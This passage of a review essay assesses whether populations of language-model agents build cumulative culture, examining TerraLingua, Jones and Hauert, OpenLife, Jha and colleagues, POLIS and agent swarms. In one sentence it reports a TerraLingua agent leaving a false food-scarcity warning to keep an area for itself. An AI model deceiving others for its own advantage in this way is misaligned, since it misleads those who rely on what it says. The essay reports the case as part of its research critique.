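The contrast between the first two rows is the main evidence that agents build on artefacts. Chains were less than a third as long when agents could not read what others had left, even though those populations had more time.

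The other rows fit less well with the researchers' argument that culture grows when agents store memory in the world and that giving agents a longer history hinders it. Populations with the longer history died out sooner, but they produced the longest chains, and their chains grew more than twice as fast per step as those in the core condition.

Chain length is also a poor measure of the number of generations. The core runs lasted about 17 maximum lifespans, so a chain of 175 has roughly ten links per lifespan. An agent could produce ten links by updating its own list of food sites ten times, without teaching another agent anything.

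### Checking the observer

The accuracy of the chains depends on Claude's judgement of ancestry. The researchers say they compared its analyses with human assessments, but they do not report the results.

Small error rates matter in long chains. If each link is independently correct with probability *p*, a chain of 175 links is entirely correct with probability *p*¹⁷⁵. That is 17 per cent when *p* is 0.99 and about 0.01 per cent when *p* is 0.95, in which case the chain would contain about nine false links on average. Choosing the longest chain makes this worse, because one false link can join two unrelated chains into a long one.

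Claude found 51 links even in the condition with unreadable artefacts, where agents could not read each other's artefacts. Some of these links may reflect real influence, because agents may have remembered their own earlier texts or heard about others' in messages. But Claude may also have inferred descent when two agents running on the same model simply had the same idea. The longer history may also have lengthened chains partly by giving Claude more past events to link to.

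Researchers could check the ancestors Claude identifies in two ways. They could offer it candidate ancestors from a different run and count how many it accepts, since all of those links would be false. They could also rerun a step without the supposed ancestor and see whether the agent still writes much the same text.

A simpler measure in the study, the share of agents who read each artefact, relies less on interpretation. On average, 41 per cent of the agents in an artefact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of agents outside. Artefacts therefore had readers, but some difference between the two figures is inevitable because the communities are partly defined by who exchanged artefacts and met one another.

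Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each artefact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with everything earlier in the run. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it was among the first artefacts and had nothing earlier to resemble. Most artefacts scored 0. In the core condition, 0.21 per cent of artefacts scored above 4.2, compared with 0.12 per cent when artefacts were unreadable and 1.06 per cent when food was plentiful. The researchers consider the last figure a sign of noise rather than progress because the chains in that condition were shorter.

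### Longer chains without longer survival

Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria also require performance to improve. In TerraLingua, the natural measure of performance is survival, and readable artefacts did not improve it. Populations lasted about a third longer when no agent could read the artefacts, which the researchers suggest is because those agents had less to think about. Reading could also do harm. For example, one agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it would have the area to itself.

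The researchers instead measured the complexity of the texts, combining how rare their words were, how unpredictable they were to a small language model, how deeply their sentences were nested and how large they remained after compression. Core artefacts averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 when artefacts were unreadable. But a text can become more complex without becoming more useful, and longer texts score higher on the compression measure.

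The creative condition gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its artefacts were the most complex, at 0.73, yet its populations lasted only 108 steps on average, barely longer than one lifespan, because agents neglected food and hardly reproduced. A sentence in the prompt therefore raised complexity more than many generations of reading and rewriting did.

TerraLingua's agents seem to build on texts left by other agents, sometimes after the agents who wrote them have died. It is unknown whether the later texts are better than the earlier ones. A direct test would be to give newborn agents either early or late survival guides from the same run and compare how long the two groups live.

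### Preserving a text that decays

TerraLingua's artefacts can last forever, so a tradition may survive there only because nobody deletes it. Jones and Hauert ruled this out by using a store whose contents decay, so that groups of three agents without memory had to rewrite any text to keep it. They use "culture" in Sperber's sense, to mean a structure of meaning that sustains itself for longer than any stored text can last, which is about 16 cycles.

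Besides tracing names, they tested whether longer patterns survived. They split each run's output into 1,000-character passages, represented each passage's meaning as a vector, and looked for sequences of passages that resembled earlier sequences. In all ten runs, sequences more than 15 cycles apart matched in a more structured way than they did after the researchers shuffled the passages.

This is good evidence of continuity, but a fixed format could produce much of it. In four of the runs, agents adopted templates and wrote a new set of entries every cycle, with labels such as "overview", "reflection" and "koan". Keeping the entries in the same order makes distant cycles resemble each other even if the content is new. The template may be a tradition, since agents had to find it in the store to continue it. But every prompt gave the cycle number, which probably encouraged all the groups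 to organise their files by cycle.

In the runs that used templates, 5 to 18 per cent of the characters that agents read from the store were corrupted, compared with 38 to 52 per cent in four runs where agents kept adding to a few large files. Across all runs, the corrupted share of the store rose quickly at first, then levelled off and fell slightly. This fall is the study's closest sign of improvement. It could mean that agents inherited better ways of storing text, but Jones and Hauert had no lone agents for comparison and did not set out to measure performance. They also note that they never varied the rate of decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the behaviour.

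Agents outside the laboratory face a similar problem whenever they restart without memory. *OpenLife* (2026) describes deployed agents that kept diaries for their later selves. One chose the name "sami" and rewrote its central instructions around a greeting that began, "To the next self who wakes up". When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the community flagged it so that others could learn of the fraud without being cheated. The warning is useful inherited knowledge, but it is only one step, and a ratchet requires a second agent to improve on the first one's work.

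### When copying narrows the search

According to *TerraLingua*, Nisioti and colleagues found in 2024 that groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected. Derex and Boyd had reported in 2016 that partial connection also increases accumulation in groups of people. Too much communication may hold a group back because agents that copy a good solution have less reason to look for a better one. If everyone sees the first good idea immediately, everyone may start from it, whereas separate subgroups can develop different ideas and combine them later.

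Jha and colleagues measured this cost in 2026. They compared groups with solo agents by counting every token that every agent spends:

ΔJ(C) = J(social population at cost C) − J(solo population at cost C).

*J* is average performance, and *C* is the total number of tokens the population uses. Suppose one agent uses a million tokens to develop a skill and four others use 10,000 each to copy it, for a total of 1.04 million. The fair comparison is with five solo agents that use the same total, or 208,000 tokens each. Without this correction, a group could appear to learn better when it had only searched more.

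In the experiment with 25 options, a simple algorithm that could observe its peers earned about 26 more units over 100 rounds than the same algorithm working alone, so the peers had useful information. The language models did not clearly benefit. Their reward per token fell by 30 to 52 per cent when they could observe others, although the fall was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Groups running on GPT-OSS-20B tried far fewer options than solo agents did. Qwen agents sometimes used so many tokens deciding whom to watch that they had none left to act, and they completed a choice in 81 per cent of rounds instead of 98 per cent. Reserving tokens for action and forcing some independent search fixed these faults, but still did not make social learners reliably better than solo learners under the same rules.

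The experiment with skill files comes closer to a ratchet. Groups of five agents worked on files for following complicated instructions. Each round, an agent could revise a file, test one, copy a peer's or leave its collection alone. After 49 rounds, 83 per cent of the files in use in GPT-OSS-120B groups and 57 per cent in GLM-5.3-Flash groups had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again.

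Yet at equal cost, GPT-OSS groups scored only 0.14 percentage points above solo agents (standard error 0.35), and GLM groups scored 0.98 points above them (standard error 0.85). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. GPT-OSS groups did use about a third fewer tokens for learning, partly because agents that copied a file didn't have to test a new one.

Later agents built on earlier work, but on very little of it. Solo populations kept more separate lineages of files than groups did, averaging 4.8 against one with GPT-OSS and 5 against 2.3 with GLM.

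When Jha and colleagues allowed GLM agents exactly four observations of peers each, agents that spread them over the whole run finished 2.4 points above agents that used them all in the first ten rounds. They also finished 3.0 points above solo agents, though this comparison of final scores does not equalise cost. There was more to copy later in the run because more peers had revised the original file. Agents may therefore be able to accumulate improvements but be poor at deciding when to copy. Even when a rule chose at random between private revision and copying a peer, GLM groups scored an estimated 1.6 points higher at equal cost than agents managed by a standard solo search program.

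### Loops that engineers design

The clearest gains come from systems in which engineers decide what to keep. Besides peer checks and training, Zhuang's POLIS adjusts problem difficulty to the models' ability and favors correct solutions that the models also find clear. Its four models gained an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points across four benchmarks, and performance rose steadily over the rounds. They also scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than with the best method in which a model learns from its own solutions.

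These gains depended on peer checking. Without it, average accuracy fell from 54.8 per cent to 37.8 per cent, below the roughly 41.5 per cent that the same four models had averaged before any of this training. Unchecked learning from one another therefore seems to have made them worse, presumably because they trained on each other's mistakes.

Unlike TerraLingua, POLIS has a stated measure of performance and repeated gains. It is less clear that the models learned anything that none of them could have produced before, because training can make a model reliably give an answer that it previously found only once in 50 attempts. Giving the original models very many attempts per problem, then comparing them with the trained models, would help separate new ability from better use of old ability.

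Agents can also build on one another's work without further training. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps Beyond Ideal Quantum* (2026) describes a search in physics for ways to strengthen an unusual quantum state of matter. Swarms of agents outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. According to the paper, this was because agents in the swarms searched more widely, combined ideas and extended one another's findings. The paper also traces the chains of findings that led to the largest advances.

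First, a swarm could outscore isolated agents without any culture, simply because it has more agents. One swarm had 48, while each comparison appears to have used only two isolated agents. If every agent had an independent 5 per cent chance of a major discovery (an invented figure), at least one of 48 would succeed 91 per cent of the time, and at least one of two only about 10 per cent. Comparing the swarm with 48 isolated agents would show how much the exchange of findings added. The recorded chains are better evidence of accumulation than the difference in scores.

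### Who supplies the improvement?

The table applies the four core criteria to these studies. In the first three rows, researchers or developers provided the surroundings and agents decided what to write and keep, so what happened was largely unplanned. In the last two, people set a definite goal in advance. Jha and colleagues' agents fall in between, since they chose what to copy but a program proposed and scored their revisions.

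| Study | Agents make something new | Others take it up | Performance improves | Improvements follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Yes | Not shown, and survival was shorter with readable artefacts | Revisions do, but nobody tested whether they were better |
| Jones and Hauert | Yes | Yes | Not directly measured | Not shown |
| *OpenLife* | Yes | Yes | Plausible for the scam warning | Not shown |
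| Jha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not clearly beyond solo learning at equal cost | Skills pass through repeated revisions |
| Zhuang | Yes | Yes, through training | Yes | Yes |
| *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps Beyond Ideal Quantum* | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the swarms also had more agents | Yes, in the recorded chains |

The donor game belongs with the designed loops, because its program decided which strategies survived, and the message-board experiments were too short to qualify.

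As with selection, a result can still count if researchers supply the test of success. The important difference is whether the system only shows which designs work or also sets which designs every agent must inherit. POLIS does both. TerraLingua shows which agents survive, but not which texts helped them.

A better experiment would give agents objects that either work or fail, and leave copying to them. SwarmWorld, by Pal, Wang and Buehler, has some of these features. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that build lasting artefacts from materials in a shared space, and a deterministic simulator that evaluates what happens. According to its abstract, the SwarmWorld paper examines whether such agents, without central direction, can build working technologies and outperform independent search. Using a simulator to judge progress would avoid TerraLingua's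 dependence on another language model. To establish a ratchet, the experiment would also need to show that agents who inherit late technologies get further than agents who inherit early ones, and further than isolated agents with the same total budget.
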